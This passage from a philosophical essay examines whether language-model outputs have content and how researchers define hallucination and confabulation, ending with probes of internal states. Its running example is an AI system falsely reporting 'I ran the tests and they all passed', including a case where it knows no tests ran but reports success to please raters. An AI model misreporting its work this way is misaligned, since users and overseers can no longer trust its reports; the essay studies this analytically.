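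This evidence is weaker for printed text. Stone and Stojnić accept that "her" can refer to Thatcher if the speaker stresses it, and a reader can imagine the stress. Their rules also leave some choices open. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz was reacting to what Phil did, and to Stanley if she was doing something similar to him. They treat the two readings as two sentences with different underlying structures. If a model prints these words, something about the network or the surrounding text would have to determine which structure they have.

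### What the best interpretation assigns

Even if a printed sentence has its ordinary English meaning, we can't tell from that meaning what the system itself represents as true. In 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that researchers try to find out, and he called this work *propositional interpretability*. A *propositional attitude* is an attitude to a claim, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. Propositional interpretability explains an AI system's workings and behaviour in terms of such attitudes, or of whatever plays a similar role in a machine. Finding an activation pattern for Peano isn't enough, because the same pattern could occur whether the system represented him as having proved the theorem or as not having proved it. Chalmers challenges researchers to build tools that record a system's relevant attitudes over time, which he calls *thought logging*.

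Such a tool would need a rule for getting from activations and behaviour to attitudes. One source of rules is *radical interpretation*, which the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis developed for people. Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets speakers of an unknown language and can observe only which sentences they accept and when. Whether they accept a sentence depends on both what it means and what they believe, so the interpreter has to work out both from the same observations. Davidson's solution, the *principle of charity*, was to assume that the speakers are mostly right and work out the meanings from there. Lewis started from all the physical facts about a person and asked which combination of beliefs, desires and meanings would fit them best. A strong version of this view holds that a state has its content simply because the best interpretation assigns it that content.

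### Charity towards a system that is often wrong

Charity allows for error because it applies to many sentences at once. In a simplified version, the best interpretation is the one that makes the most accepted sentences true. Suppose a model produces 50 sentences with the name "Peano", of which 45 are true of Peano and the other five credit him with Gödel's work. Then 45 sentences are true if the name stands for Peano, and about five are true if it stands for Gödel. So the name stands for Peano, and Example A is false.

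But suppose the model only ever produces the five mistaken sentences. T is then 0 if the name stands for Peano and 5 if it stands for Gödel, so a charitable interpreter picks Gödel and the mistaken sentences count as true. Luke raised this problem for the description theory. Similarly, in Example C, if a system often reports tests that it never ran, and the code usually would have passed them, a charitable interpreter favours reading "I ran the tests and they all passed" as "the code would pass the tests", which removes the error that matters to the user.

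A better rule is to attribute to speakers errors we can explain rather than truths we can't. In an example from the philosopher Richard Grandy, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. A man in front of him, who isn't a philosopher, is drinking water from a martini glass. The only man with a real martini is a philosopher, but he is out of sight in the garden. An interpreter who maximized the number of true statements would take Paul to mean the man in the garden, but Paul obviously means the man he can see. Lewis's version of charity also allows for such mistakes, because it attributes to the subject the beliefs that someone with the same evidence and training ought to have.

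A language model's closest equivalent to evidence and training is the text it learned from, along with later feedback. If much of that text gives a wrong answer, we should expect the model to repeat it, and we have no reason to reinterpret its words. In Example B, by contrast, we can explain the citation as an imitation of other citations, without supposing that the system represents any such article as existing. The best interpretation might therefore assign the system no false belief, even though the sentence it printed is false in English.

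It is also unclear which sentences a model accepts, since its answers can vary from run to run and some of its output is fiction. An interpreter could use the model's probabilities and activations as well as its output, and this is one reason to want the tools that Chalmers describes.

Charity also doesn't pick out a single interpretation. Suppose we let "Peano" stand for Gödel and "Gödel" for Peano, and reinterpret every predicate so that it is true of one man whenever it used to be true of the other. Every sentence keeps its truth value, so T stays the same. Lewis later proposed preferring interpretations on which words stand for more natural properties. A simpler answer for printed sentences is that the words are already English. Interpretation therefore seems more useful for working out what a system's internal states represent than what its sentences mean.

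### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that consisting of English words is enough to give an output literal meaning. They argue that an output has literal meaning only if its producer has certain intentions, and that language models don't have them.

To show that intentions are necessary, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else recognises the object and assumes that she means the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that what she said is false, because she meant the animal. More generally, they argue, the same marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so something must connect a speaker to one of them. "There is something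 in the boot", for example, could be about a car in Britain but would be about footwear in Canada. The intentions needn't be conscious. It is enough that Sita has a separate concept for each kind of bat and that one of these concepts explains her choice of words.

Stone and Stojnić can explain this case just as well, since Sita selected the word for the animal. Their account also explains the slip about rats, where going by the speaker's intention gives the wrong answer. So Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that something has to determine which word a speaker has used, but it doesn't have to be an intention.

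They give several reasons for thinking that models lack even unconscious intentions:

- A model gives "bat" the same vector whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. This is true only of the vector that the model starts with. Later layers adjust it to fit the surrounding words, so the two uses can come apart.
- The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing tells it that its numbers stand for language. This may show that a model doesn't know it is using language, but a small child may not have the concept of a language either.
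- When Sita gives someone directions, she may choose between several wordings, but they all express the same belief. A model picks tokens at random, so its answers on different runs may contradict one another. This is a better reason, although it applies mainly to questions on which a model's answers do vary.

### Replies from outside and inside the model

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept much of the causal theory of reference but, like Kripke, they require an intention, which can be implicit. They also object to a proposal by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, on which a name refers to the main causal source of the information a system associates with it. On this proposal, they argue, "Muhammad" might refer to the famous boxer even in a message to another Muhammad about his credit score. This is a problem for theories on which a name has the same bearer in all of a model's output,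 but not for theories on which the bearer depends on context.

Other philosophers hold that words get their meaning from their role in reasoning. For example, the meaning of "and" may consist in two rules: we can infer "A and B" from A and B separately, and we can infer either part from "A and B". A model's output could follow these rules without any contact with the world. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit has the same structure if its output is on exactly when both inputs are on, but the circuit doesn't mean "and". They conclude that a model's "and" can express conjunction only if the sentences it joins already have content. This is a good reply to the claim that inferential roles are sufficient for meaning, but not to the view that the sentences get their content from English.

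Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject Lederman and Mahowald's suggestion that models preserve meaning somewhat as photocopiers do. They imagine that people had spoken English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and had produced text with the same statistical patterns. Training would have given the model the same weights, and it would have produced the same output. They infer that models are sensitive to statistical patterns and not to whether anyone could understand the text. But a photocopier would also produce the same marks in both cases, and they accept that photocopies are meaningful. The copies would mean one thing in English and another in English*. The thought experiment therefore doesn't rule out that a model's output gets its meaning from the language of its training text.

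### What becomes of falsity if the outputs mean nothing

An output without content can't be false, so on this view Example C isn't a false report.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the output seems meaningful because readers give it an *ersatz meaning* by pretending that a competent speaker of English produced it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that bats can. The reader takes "bat" to mean the animal because that reading is relevant and likely to be informative. On this view, the answer itself means nothing, but the reader can still learn something true from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open how the reader does so, since it can't be by believing what someone has told them.

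They describe hallucinations as sentences that are false on their most natural interpretation. Researchers could count errors in that sense without deciding whether the outputs have meaning of their own, so the view would change few measurements, but it does change what we can say to someone misled by an output. Stone and Stojnić imagine a doctor who writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child but accidentally sends it to a nurse, who then tests a patient at four. It would be bizarre to tell the nurse that the message only seemed to say something, and it seems equally strange to say this to a programmer who relied on Example C.

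Hattiangadi and Schoubye recommend that readers choose the ersatz meaning with the greatest expected benefit for our knowledge. But like simple charity, this favours readings that turn false outputs into true ones. A reader who suspected that the theorem was Gödel's could avoid a false belief by taking "Peano" in Example A to mean Gödel. To rule this out, we have to require readers to follow the conventions of English. The ersatz meaning will then usually match the meaning that Green and Stone and Stojnić say the sentence already has.

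### Whether models assert anything

Even if a model's sentences have content, the model may not be asserting them. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present language models can't assert anything. The paper uses "assertion" for something narrower than putting a sentence forward as true, namely the kind of speech that passes on knowledge by giving one's word. The argument is roughly this:

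1. Cooperative speakers need *discursive respect*, a disposition to give proper weight to what their conversational partner is trying to achieve, and to act accordingly.
2. Present language models can't have discursive respect.
3. So they can't be cooperative speakers.
4. To assert something is to use an ability to pass on knowledge in the way that successful assertions do.
5. Having that ability requires being able to speak cooperatively.
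6. So present language models can't assert anything.

The case for step 2 is that when someone shows you respect in a shared project, you owe them respect in return. You owe a friend an explanation or an apology if you walk away while they are mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is answering. Almotahari infers that the chatbot did not respect you in the first place, and suggests that this is because disrespect can't harm it.

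This seems to make assertion depend on the wrong thing. Imagine a system that reliably works out what people want to know, checks its answers and corrects its mistakes, but can't suffer any harm. We might owe it no apology, but that doesn't seem to affect how people gain knowledge from it. Almotahari can reply that they gain it as they would from a reliable signal, such as a monkey's call, and not from someone's word. This distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't affect whether the system's sentences are true or false. Almotahari accepts that some very young children don't assert anything either by this standard, but those children still say false things.

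Almotahari also uses the argument to question whether models understand what they produce. Someone who didn't know that chess players try to win wouldn't understand winning. Similarly, understanding truth may require knowing how to avoid asserting falsehoods for the sake of one's listeners. If models lack this knowledge, they may not know what their sentences mean. Green's argument still holds in that case, because the Swahili words kept their meaning even though the speaker didn't know what they meant.

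### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word *bullshit* for what people say when they don't care whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it. Fisher (2024) discusses an argument by Hicks and colleagues that "bullshit" describes ChatGPT's output better than "lies" or "hallucinations". They call bullshit *hard* if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about what they are up to, and *soft* if not. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. If it has no intentions, it can't intend to tell the truth. If it has intentions, its design suggests that it intends to sound convincing, and that truth matters only when it helps with that. This second point is plausible for a model trained only to predict the next word, but weaker where later training rewards correct answers.

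Fisher objects that if a model has no mind, it may not be a speaker. Wind in the trees can sound like someone saying "shhh", but the wind isn't saying anything, so it isn't indifferent to the truth of what it says. Fisher therefore proposes a definition that doesn't require a mind. On this definition, a language model bullshits if it responds to a request for facts, rather than fiction, with a claim it hasn't first assessed for truth.

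On this definition, language models can bullshit but don't have to, because developers can add safeguards that assess claims before the user sees them. In October 2023, Fisher gave ChatGPT a prompt about John Major, a former British prime minister, falling into a pond. It produced a detailed story in which Major climbed out soaked and smiling in front of photographers. In November, it replied to the same prompt that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher thought it seemed to have started checking its answers, but two answers are weak evidence of this. Random sampling can produce different answers from the same model, and further training could have made the denial more likely without adding any check.

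For Fisher, whether a system is bullshitting depends on how it produced a claim, not on whether the claim is true. A network that cites a real article without assessing the citation at all is still bullshitting. An agent that searches the library, finds a faked record, and cites the article on that basis isn't bullshitting, although its citation is false.

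## How each account defines hallucination and confabulation

Someone who calls Example B a hallucination may mean that the citation is false, or that the system had no good reason to produce it. An agent misled by a faked library record had a good reason to produce a false citation, and a model that makes up a title may happen to name a real article. The accounts of content differ in which of these problems they can explain, so they suggest different definitions of hallucination.

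### The three examples under each account

The table applies six accounts to Example A ("Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete"), Example B (a citation of an article that doesn't exist) and Example C ("I ran the tests and they all passed", when no tests had run).

| What fixes content | Example A | Example B | Example C | Whose error is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of the words | Says that Giuseppe Peano proved the theorem. False. | The title refers to nothing, but the citation makes a false claim about its authors and the journal. | Says that "I" ran the tests. False, whether "I" is the network or the whole system. | The sentence is wrong, but the system may be unable to notice. |
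| Function of internal states | A state misrepresents who proved the theorem if training rewarded getting this right. Otherwise it may correctly track what people write. | A state misrepresents the literature only if training penalised invented citations. | A state misrepresents what happened only if some reward depended on the log. | The system's own if a state fails at its function. Otherwise only the reader's. |
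| Errors the system can detect | With a search tool, roughly "a search will confirm this". False. Without one, perhaps no content for the system. | With a search tool, roughly "a search will find this". False. Without one, perhaps no content for the system. | With access to the log, roughly "the log shows a test run". False. Without it, perhaps no content for the system. | The system's own if it can register the failure. Otherwise only the reader's. |
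| Public language | The ordinary English meaning. False. | Says that these authors published this article. False. | The ordinary English meaning. False. | The sentence is wrong. Nothing follows about the system's states. |
| Best interpretation | The sentence is false. The system has a false belief if that best explains its other output. | The sentence is false, but the system may have no belief about the article. | The sentence is false, but the system may have no belief about the tests. | The system's own only if the best interpretation gives it a false belief. |
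| Nothing (no content) | Neither true nor false. | Neither true nor false. | Neither true nor false. | Only the reader's. |

Some of these accounts are compatible. The accounts based on function and detectable error mainly explain the content of internal states, while the account based on public language explains the content of printed sentences. So someone can hold that Example A is false in English even though no state of the network is mistaken. Only the account in the last row rules out calling the printed sentence false.

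The accounts disagree most about Example B, because each requires something different for the output to be correct. If the journal had published the article but the library had never recorded it, the citation would be true in English, but an agent that expected to find a record would still register a failure. If the article didn't exist but the library had a fake record of it, the citation would be false and the agent would register no failure. If many writers cited the article although it didn't exist, a state with the function of predicting text would still perform that function.

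Under the function-based account, the classification of Example C depends on whether training compared such reports with the log; under the detectable-error account, it depends on whether the network can read the log now. The word "I" in the report could also refer to either the network or the whole system. If the surrounding program had run the tests automatically, without any request from the network, and they had passed, the report would be true of the whole system but false of the network, even though the network would have produced the same words for the same reasons.

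### Failed reference and missing control

The causal theory of reference suggests defining a hallucination as an output containing a name that refers to nothing. This definition covers the invented title in Example B. It doesn't cover Example A, because Peano existed, or Example C, because the tests may well exist even though nobody ran them. It also wrongly covers "Santa Claus does not exist", which is true.

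A better definition asks whether the facts control the output. An output that asserts p is a hallucination if the system would have been just as likely to assert p had p been false. Let O be the event that the system asserts p, and let T be the event that the text it learned from says p. If the facts affect the output only through that text, then

P(O | p) − P(O | not p) = [P(T | p) − P(T | not p)] × [P(O | T) − P(O | not T)].

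The first bracket measures how closely the text follows the facts, and the second how closely the output follows the text. If either is zero, so is control. For a popular misconception, writers may repeat the claim 90% of the time whether or not it is true, so the first bracket is 0, however faithfully the model repeats what they wrote. For an invented citation, the text might mention the article 80% of the time if it existed and never if it didn't, so the first bracket is 0.8. But if the model would produce the citation just as often whether or not the text mentions the article, the second bracket is 0.

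This definition counts both cases as hallucinations, although the model departed from what it had learned only in the second. If we restricted the definition to cases like the second, a model that reliably repeated falsehoods it had learned would never hallucinate.

Facts that change after training are also a problem for the control definition. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, the present facts would no longer control what a model with fixed weights says about the capital. Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, classes such errors as outdated knowledge rather than hallucination. For Xu, a hallucination comes either from false memorization, where an answer conflicts with facts in the training data, or from false generalization to cases the data didn't cover. The control definition can make the same distinction if it refers to the facts at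 the time of training.

Teleosemantics suggests a different definition, in which a hallucination comes from an internal state that has failed at its function. But if a model has only been pretrained, many of its fluent falsehoods would not count as hallucinations, because the states behind them successfully predicted text.

### Unused checks and missing evidence

One could define a hallucination as an assertion that the system could have checked but didn't, if what matters is whether a system can detect its own errors. This fits our reaction to an agent that has a library search but cites an article without searching for it. Oddly, though, if a model without tools invents 100 citations, none of them is a hallucination under this definition. If its developers add a search tool and the model produces the same citations without using it, all 100 are hallucinations.

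The definition also covers many true assertions. A model with a calculator that writes "2 + 2 = 4" from memory has skipped a check it could have made, but nobody would call that a hallucination. We could also require the assertion to be false, or require a check only where the system is likely to be wrong. The second version would make hallucination a kind of negligence and would need a standard for how much checking is enough.

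Another option is to call an assertion p a hallucination if no system state that could influence the output is evidence for or against p, so that P(s | p) = P(s | not p) for every such state s. This covers Example B when the model has no tools and learned nothing relevant. Taken strictly, however, it covers hardly anything, because some weak evidence is almost always available. Even the length of a title may be some evidence of whether the article exists. A usable version would need a threshold below which evidence is ignored.

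This definition and the one based on control can give different results. Suppose the log is in the network's input and some activation registers that no tests ran, but the system reports success anyway. Under the definition based on control, the report is a hallucination because the facts don't control it. Under this one, it is something closer to a lie because one of the system's states bears on it.

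### Falsity and the formal definition

The public-language account defines a hallucination most simply, as an assertion that is false given what its words mean. Many researchers use the term in roughly this way. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) describes hallucinations as factual statements without corresponding facts. Researchers who think that model outputs have no content can use almost the same definition if they count a sentence as a hallucination when it is false on its most natural reading.

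Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes a formal version of this idea. A function f assigns one correct output to every input. A model h hallucinates if, however many training examples it has seen, there is at least one input s for which h(s) ≠ f(s). Some researchers have used this definition to argue that hallucination is inevitable. In outline, the proof for a single model runs as follows:

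1. List the successive stages of the model's training as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and list the possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
2. Choose f so that f(s₀) differs from h₀(s₀), f(s₁) differs from h₁(s₁), and so on.
3. Every stage of the model is then wrong about at least one input.

The proof defines the correct answers so that they conflict with the model's, so it doesn't show that a model must be wrong about any particular fact, such as who proved the incompleteness theorem. Xu also objects that many questions have several acceptable answers, and that this definition makes "I don't know" a hallucination whenever f gives a different answer.

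### Unfaithfulness to a source

The earliest definitions for text generators were about whether the output matched its source text, not whether it was true. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) write in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that machine translation researchers first used the word for translations unrelated to the original text. Researchers working on summaries then applied it to anything the source document didn't support, even if it was true.

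Researchers came to distinguish two kinds of hallucination. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source. In Cossio's example, an article says that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the summary says that the regulator rejected it. An *extrinsic* hallucination is a claim that nobody can verify from the source. *Chinese Chat Room*, a philosophical paper, gives the example of a system adding that Leonardo da Vinci liked long walks, which may well be true.

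The same sentence can count as a hallucination under one of these definitions but not under another. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while someone who studies factual questions might call it correct.

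Their solution is to state the standard explicitly. An evaluator specifies a *reference world*, such as a document, a database or the state of a web page, and a policy for resolving conflicts between sources. A function then marks each claim in the output as true, false or unknown, and the output is a hallucination if any claim is false. For example, an agent that says it will click the "Submit" button is hallucinating if the page's code contains only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons.

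This makes evaluations easier to compare, but the definition is less about internal states than Liu and colleagues suggest. They describe hallucination as inaccurate internal world modelling, and they want to exclude cases in which a model has some grasp of its uncertainty but training has rewarded confident answers. But their formal definition covers only claims in the output. Example C would still count as hallucination if the system had registered that no tests had run and reported success because raters liked such reports. They also accept that a language model with an excellent internal picture of the world could hallucinate by making overconfident statements. In practice, the definition classes a claim as hallucination if it is false relative to a stated standard, which fits the public-language account.

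### What a reader of reliable content would conclude

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, compare a model's output with what a person could have learned by reading. For a person in situation h, who has certain background knowledge and a question, they define two sets:

- P_human(h) contains the propositions that an idealised person could draw from consulting and interpreting reliable content.
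- P_AI(h) contains the propositions that a human interpreter finds in the model's output.

The model does not hallucinate in that situation if and only if P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), meaning that everything in the output is also in the human set. Suppose the question is what photosynthesis needs, and the human set contains light, carbon dioxide and water. The answer "light, carbon dioxide and soil" contains a hallucination because soil is not in the human set, but "light and carbon dioxide" is only incomplete. A refusal to answer expresses no propositions, and the empty set is a subset of every set, so a refusal is never a hallucination on this definition, though it can be on the formal definition that Cossio describes.

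Floridi and colleagues explicitly define hallucinations as unwarranted statements, not simply untrue ones. If a customer-service chatbot for the payments company Klarna gives correct advice about writing Python code, the advice is a hallucination under their definition because the company's customer-service material doesn't support it. Most people would say the chatbot had gone off topic. Conversely, a model can repeat a falsehood without hallucinating if the content that people rely on contains it.

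Examples A and B are hallucinations on this definition, because reliable content credits Gödel with the theorem and doesn't contain the article. Example C depends on what we count as content. If it includes the log, a reader would conclude that no tests ran. If it includes only published text, no reader could conclude that the system had run any tests, so even a true report of a test run would be a hallucination. Similarly, whether a correct proof of a new theorem is a hallucination depends on how much the idealised reader can work out from existing mathematics.

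The definition also helps identify safe answers to ambiguous questions. Suppose one person in Britain and another in France ask, in identical words, which side of the road to drive on. Floridi and colleagues show that an answer is safe in both situations only if it belongs to both human sets. "On the left in Britain and on the right in France" meets this condition, but "on the left" does not.

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the field, defines factual hallucination by comparison with the training data. A statement that no training example supports is a factual hallucination even if it is correct, because the survey treats such statements as failures of reasoning. But its formula compares a statement with one training example at a time, so a sound conclusion drawn from two documents together could count as a hallucination, even though much of good reasoning involves drawing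 such conclusions.

### Confident errors

Some researchers add a condition about how the model presents its answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, where "confident" means only that the response doesn't express uncertainty. Kim, Gal and colleagues examined papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error.

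The condition is reasonable because a reader warned that a citation may be wrong knows to check it. It also partly follows from the idea that a hallucination is an assertion, since "this article may exist" doesn't assert that it does. However, a model could avoid hallucinating in this sense by adding "I'm not sure" to every answer, no matter how likely each one was to be wrong.

### Confabulation as a clinical term

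Some writers prefer "confabulation" because hallucination in people is a disorder of perception, and a model that produces text may perceive nothing. But doctors and philosophers also disagree about how to define confabulation.

*Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, who has memory impairments after damage to the frontal part of his brain. He correctly says that he is married and has four children, but he says he has been married for four months when it has been 30 years. Asked how he could have four children after four months of marriage, he says that they are adopted, which is also untrue. Henry is filling gaps in his memory with whatever seems plausible given what he knows, rather than lying.

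A language model clearly resembles such a patient, especially when the model supports one made-up claim with another. According to *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia*, clinicians also distinguish confabulations provoked by direct questions from spontaneous ones, and most of a chatbot's would be provoked. But the clinical definitions assume that the speaker believes what he says, as Henry does, and it is disputed whether a model believes anything.

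Many clinical definitions also require the claim to be false. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, argues that this is a mistake, because a confabulation can be true by luck. For example, a hypochondriac with little or no evidence might seem to remember having had thyroid cancer, and in fact have had a cancer that nobody detected.

On an alternative definition from the philosopher William Hirstein, Jan confabulates that p if and only if Jan claims that p, believes it, is confident of it, has poor grounds for it, doesn't know that the grounds are poor, and *should* know. The last condition resembles the idea that a hallucination is an assertion the system could have checked.

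Bernecker objects that people can't be obliged to know what they have no way of finding out. In one experiment, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of tights tended to pick the pair on the right. They explained their choice by the knit or the sheerness, and they had no introspective access to the real cause. Similarly, it is hard to say that a model without tools *should* know that an article doesn't exist. Hirstein explains "should know" as what someone would know if their brain were working properly. Applying this to a model would require an account of what it means for the network to work properly, which raises the questions about function again.

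Bernecker's own definition, which is the control definition applied to memory, is that a confabulation lacks the right causal connection to the past. A person who genuinely remembers an event would not represent it as they now do if they had not represented it that way at the time. Bernecker imagines Jane, whose depression makes her remember every friendly person as unfriendly. She meets Jennifer, who really is unfriendly, and later seems to remember this. Her claim is true, and the meeting helped to cause it, but she would have made the same claim if Jennifer had seemed friendly. A system that ends every task with "I ran the tests and they all passed" is in the same position when that is true.

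Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, instead defines confabulation by unreliability. For example, a patient known as SD said he had won a race the day before and received a piece of meat, which was put on his right knee. He had been a runner and had once injured that knee in a race, so his memory had combined parts of different events in a way that was unlikely to produce a true account. Michaelian and Bernecker would disagree about a system that reconstructed events it had no record of but was nearly always right. Michaelian would say it was not confabulating because it was reliable, but Bernecker would still deny that it had genuine memory because the connection was missing.

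### Conflicting uses of "confabulation" for models

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines confabulations as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed.

For example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, even though the instructions were identical. Farquhar and colleagues excluded from their definition consistent errors caused by wrong training data, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

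To measure how arbitrary the answers are, they sample several, group those with the same meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is a group's share of the answers. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If six name one variant and four name another, it is about 0.67 (with natural logarithms). The entropy is calculated for each question, so correct and wrong answers to the same question get the same value, although the definition covers only the wrong ones.

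Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for confident errors that persist through every rephrasing of the question and every change of sampling settings they try. This is nearly the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use the word, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. Farquhar and colleagues' sotorasib answers would not be confabulations in the newer sense, because the model sometimes gets the question right. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time would be confabulating under the newer definition but not the older one. Under both definitions, a model confabulates if it confidently invents a different article each time and never cites a real one.

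The usual clinical definitions of confabulation include neither persistence nor variation, so the clinical sense doesn't settle which use is better. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* reports that patients feel strongly that they are right and resist correction, which fits persistent errors, but gap-filling could produce a different story each time.

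In *Language Without Propositions*, a confabulation is a claim that a model asserts with apparent certainty even though the claim isn't in the training data. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for a tendency to turn the available information into a coherent story, which can be valuable. A reported fall in "confabulation" is therefore hard to interpret unless the study defines the term.

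### Guesses, copied errors and claims nobody can check

The next table shows whether three hard cases are hallucinations, or confabulations in the last two rows, under the main definitions.

| Definition | True answer reached by guessing | Error copied from a false source | Claim nobody can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False assertion | No | Yes | Only if false, which nobody can tell |
| Assertion that the facts don't control | Yes | Yes, if the source would have made the claim anyway | Yes |
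| Assertion that the system could have checked but didn't | Yes, if it had a check | Yes, if it had another source | No |
| Assertion on which none of the system's states bears | Yes | Yes, if the source would have made the claim anyway | Yes |
| Assertion that the supplied source doesn't support | Yes, unless the source supports it | No | Yes, unless the source makes the claim |
| Confident error | No | Yes | Only if false, which nobody can tell |
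| Proposition outside what a reader of reliable content would conclude | No, if the content gives the answer | No, if the content includes the error | Yes |
| Wrong and arbitrary answer | No | No, if the model repeats it every time | Only the false answers, if they vary |
| Confident error that survives rephrasing | No | Yes, if no rephrasing yields the truth | Nobody can tell |

**A true answer reached by guessing.** Suppose a model picks between two variants of the protein at random. The same process produces the right and wrong answers, so it seems arbitrary to fault only the wrong ones. Bernecker and Michaelian would both allow for true confabulations here. Floridi and colleagues also allow for hallucinations that happen to be true, but their definition doesn't cover this one, because a reader of the medical literature would reach the same answer. The definition in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*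 has the same gap if the training data contain the answer. Both definitions depend on how the answer compares with a body of text, not on how the model reached it. To identify a lucky guess, we need evidence about the process, such as repeated answers or the network's internal states.

Michaelian describes someone who reads an inaccurate diary and thinks they are remembering what it says. This error differs from confabulation because the person contributed nothing to the content. A model that accurately summarises a mistaken article is similar. Its summary is correct if the user asked what the article says, but it is a false assertion if the user asked what happened. What the answer asserts therefore depends on the question, and an evaluator who ignores the question may penalise a faithful summary or excuse a false answer.

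How the source came to be wrong also matters. A good encyclopedia with a misprint still usually follows the facts, so the facts have some control over a model that copies from it. They have no control through a source that would have contained the same claim whatever the facts were.

**Fiction.** A model that writes a story in which Peano proves the incompleteness theorem has asserted nothing about Peano, so a definition limited to assertions excludes the story. Claims *about* fiction are harder to classify. "Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" is true as a report of the stories but false as a claim about a resident of London. Liu and colleagues discuss a model that says Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film, has a capital called Freedstadt and two million people. They mark the capital claim as false because the country is fictional, but the population claim as unknown because the country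 may have some population in the film's world. They therefore judge the first claim by the real world and the second by the film. If the model was describing a real country, both claims are false.

Sui and colleagues found that responses labelled as hallucinations read more like stories than other responses did. In one set of dialogues, hallucinated responses averaged 0.620 for story-like features and truthful ones averaged 0.518, but people had written those responses. The gap was much smaller, 0.655 against 0.638, in another set that pairs hallucinated responses from ChatGPT with correct ones. A false answer that reads like a story is still an assertion if the model gives it in reply to a factual question.

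If a model says in one run that an even number of swallows flew over Cuneo on the day Peano was born, and in another that the number was odd, one of the answers is false, but nobody can tell which. Liu and colleagues would mark both as unknown, so neither would count as a hallucination. Under Floridi and colleagues' proposed definition, both are hallucinations, because no reliable content would lead a reader to either. This definition better captures what is wrong with the answers, since the model had no basis for choosing between them and could have said that nobody knows.

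## Whether a model's internal states register its errors

Two models may produce the same sentence when one has learned the answer and the other is guessing. To tell such cases apart, or to catch a false answer before anyone relies on it, researchers look for differences in a network's internal states between true and false assertions. They have found several, but a difference that researchers can detect may not affect the network's output.

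### How researchers train a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, built theirs roughly as follows:

1. They gave a model thousands of questions with known answers, such as what the capital of Connecticut is.
2. They labelled each of the model's answers 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong.
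3. They recorded the activations, a vector h, at one layer of the network and one token of the text.
4. They fitted a linear classifier to predict the label from h. In a common version, this means finding weights w and a constant b for which 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) is close to 1 for correct answers and close to 0 for wrong ones.
5. They tested the classifier on answers it had not been trained on.

The usual score is the *AUC*, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

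A high AUC shows that the activations contain information that correlates with correctness in that dataset. It doesn't show what the information is about, because easy questions, famous names and short answers may also correlate with correctness. It also doesn't show that the network uses the information, since w and b are parameters of the researchers' classifier, not of the network.

A probe for errors also detects something other than false beliefs. Suppose some state of the network represents Peano as having proved the incompleteness theorem. That state would mark the sentence in Example A as true, just as it would mark a correct sentence about Gödel, so a probe that read it accurately would miss the error. When a probe does catch an error, either some state represented the fact correctly while the sentence was wrong, or the probe detected something else, such as how little information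 the network had.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) concerns the related problem that a probe may track the model's own judgement of an answer rather than the answer's correctness. If the judgement were right 85% of the time, a probe that tracked only the judgement would also be right 85% of the time. Only the 15% of cases where the judgement was wrong could show which of the two the probe was tracking.

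### A signal at the answer itself

Orgad and colleagues tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters, small by current standards, on ten datasets. Earlier researchers had mostly probed the last token of the question or of the whole response. But a model may answer "Hartford" and then add a remark about the city, and only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. When Orgad and colleagues probed the last token of the answer itself, the AUC for one model rose from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia questions and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics. Prompting the same model to judge its own trivia answers gave an AUC of at most 0.74. So the activations contained more information about correctness than the model's stated judgement did.

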